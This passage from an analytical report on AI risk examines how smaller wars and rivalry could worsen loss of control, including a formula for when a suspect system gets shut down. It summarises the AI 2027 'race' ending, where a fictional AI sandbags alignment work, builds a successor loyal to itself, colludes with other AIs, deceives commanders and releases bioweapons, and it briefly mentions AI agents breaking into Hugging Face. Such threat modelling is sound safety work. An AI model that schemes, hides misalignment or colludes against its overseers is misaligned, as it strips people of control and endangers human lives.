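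They test the hypothesis that such wars are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than great-power conflict, against the alternative that the two are within a factor of ten of each other. They consider three ways these wars could do harm: making a great-power war more likely, making terrorism deadlier, and increasing the harm from losing control of AI. For the first two, they break the risk into factors that multiply together and judge how a rise in conflict would change each one. They don't attempt this for loss of control, because they think the evidence is so thin that even rough numbers would give false precision. Instead they describe possible causal chains and ask whether each is plausible, whether it adds anything to what great-power conflict already does, and how bad the result would be.

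Their starting point resembles the two-factor formula. They suggest that smaller wars could raise both the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system and the harm it then does. They describe three pathways and give reasons to doubt each.

| Pathway | How a smaller war could add to the danger | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Time pressure and scarce resources push armies to use capable AI before developers have aligned it properly | Alignment may cost little, and commanders may prefer slower, reliable systems when an error could be disastrous |
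| Permissions | Governments worn down by long wars let AI replace officials and officers, and give it more information, power and autonomy | People may keep the power to override it, and AI could strengthen institutions by improving records and reducing corruption |
| Detection | Hard-to-reverse deployments and many interacting AIs make failures difficult to notice and correct | AI may make war zones easier to monitor, and isolated systems may not interact in dangerous ways |

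The deployment pathway is mostly upstream, the detection pathway is mostly downstream, and the permissions pathway is both. An AI that advises a ministry may have no real chance of a takeover, but it may gain one if the ministry loses its staff in a war and lets the AI issue orders. The war would then have turned an already deployed system into the first dangerous one, without anyone training a new model.

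Kempkey and colleagues divide the detection problem further, into three parts. Regulators may get no reliable information from a war zone. If they do learn of a failure, they may be unable to tell whether an AI caused it. Even if they know that one did, there may be nobody with both the authority and the physical access to turn it off. Better satellite images would help with the first problem but not much with the last. An inspector may know exactly what is happening inside a data centre and still be unable to reach it because two armies are fighting over the city.

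All three pathways depend on smaller states or armed groups getting AI powerful enough to be dangerous. They might get it as companies release the weights of better models, but the most advanced systems will probably appear first in the great powers. A civil war is therefore more likely to affect a later dangerous system than the first one.

Smaller wars could also affect the first system indirectly. Kempkey and colleagues think these wars probably speed up military competition in AI, because armies test new systems in them and rivals see the results. A war between two minor powers could therefore push developers in countries that aren't fighting to work faster.

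Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative of their three topics and a priority for further work. They are unsure whether smaller wars add to the deployment pressure that ordinary competition over AI would create anyway. This seems to be the most serious doubt, since American companies were already cutting testing times in peacetime.

### Keeping a suspect system running

A rival can also make it harder to turn off a system that people already suspect. Say that leaving a misaligned system running would cost *L*, that the chance it is misaligned is *p*, and that shutting it down would cost *K* because a rival would gain ground. A government or company that weighs these costs shuts the system down only if

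*p* > *K*/*L*

If *L* is 100 and *K* is 5, a 5% suspicion is enough to act on. If a close rival raises *K* to 40, the developer needs a 40% suspicion. Early evidence of misalignment is likely to be weak, especially if the AI is trying to hide it, so a developer with a close rival may never see enough to act. If the decision comes when the AI is already working throughout the company, rivalry would remove one of the last chances to correct a mistake, before any takeover attempt has begun.

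The true value of *K* may be lower than frightened officials believe. Parrack's estimate of a nine-to-one American advantage in computing power suggests that the United States could pause without losing its lead. Kokotajlo adds that Chinese companies largely build on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a temporary government ban on improving the most capable models, including those that companies keep for internal use. The government could enforce the ban by making companies use all their computing power to run models.

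However, a ban on improving models is easier to accept than a shutdown. Under the ban, a company can keep using its best AI, even if that system is suspect. Shutting it down could halt most of the company's programming and research overnight, since AIs do so much of that work.

The feared rival may also be another company in the same country. In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the leading American company has two American competitors only a month behind. It would lose its lead in a five-week shutdown even if China had no AI programme. A rule covering all three companies would remove this pressure not to shut down, but a treaty with China would not.

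### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the non-profit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes such a decision in detail. The scenario splits into two endings, and the "race" ending follows rivalry through both stages.

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which has stolen one of its earlier models. Fear of China has already made OpenBrain keep its best models from the public and from American allies. Under new security rules, it also sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety, in case they talk to outsiders. By autumn 2027 its newest AI, Agent-4, runs its cybersecurity, because Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker and the danger of Chinese infiltration is extreme. This precaution against human spies has put a misaligned AI in control of the company's defences.

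Researchers then find evidence against Agent-4. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. Tests of its internal activity suggest that it thinks a lot about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to replace it with the previous model. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. In the formula above, *p* is high enough to frighten people but lower than *K*/*L*.

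Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. By November OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent has widened slightly, to three months. China's leader, now afraid of misalignment as well as the United States, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the president agrees. In October they had continued because their lead was narrow, so rivalry can evidently prevent a pause through ambition as well as fear.

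In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is developing terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries build automated factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two governments make peace and agree to replace their AIs with one they believe will serve both nations. The new AI is a compromise between the misaligned AIs, which had already agreed to support each other against the humans. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons, and most people die within hours.

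The irrelevance claim fits the attack of 2030 very well. The United States and China are at peace when it comes, and their good relations don't help them. The peace agreement even makes things slightly easier for the AI, because it puts both countries' machines under a single system. Rivalry has its effect three years earlier, when it helps keep Agent-4 running.

It is less clear that the arms build-up of 2028 affected who won. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control. If so, the robots changed only how the AI won, and the scenario supports the point about shutdowns better than it supports Shulman's point about armies.

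A scenario is weak evidence because its writers choose what happens. In the other ending, which starts from the same vote, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The two endings show that one can consistently believe both that rivalry decides the outcome and that nobody could win once the attack begins, but they don't show how likely either belief is to be true.

Kokotajlo said in July 2026 that events were going roughly as he had expected. He thought alignment looked a little worse than in his scenario, which had nothing in 2026 as flagrant as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Governance looked better to him because the Trump administration had been more willing to stand up to the leading company than the government in his story. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that his group proposed that month to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to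 80,000 Hours, the group itself puts the chance of something like its plan happening at 5–20%.
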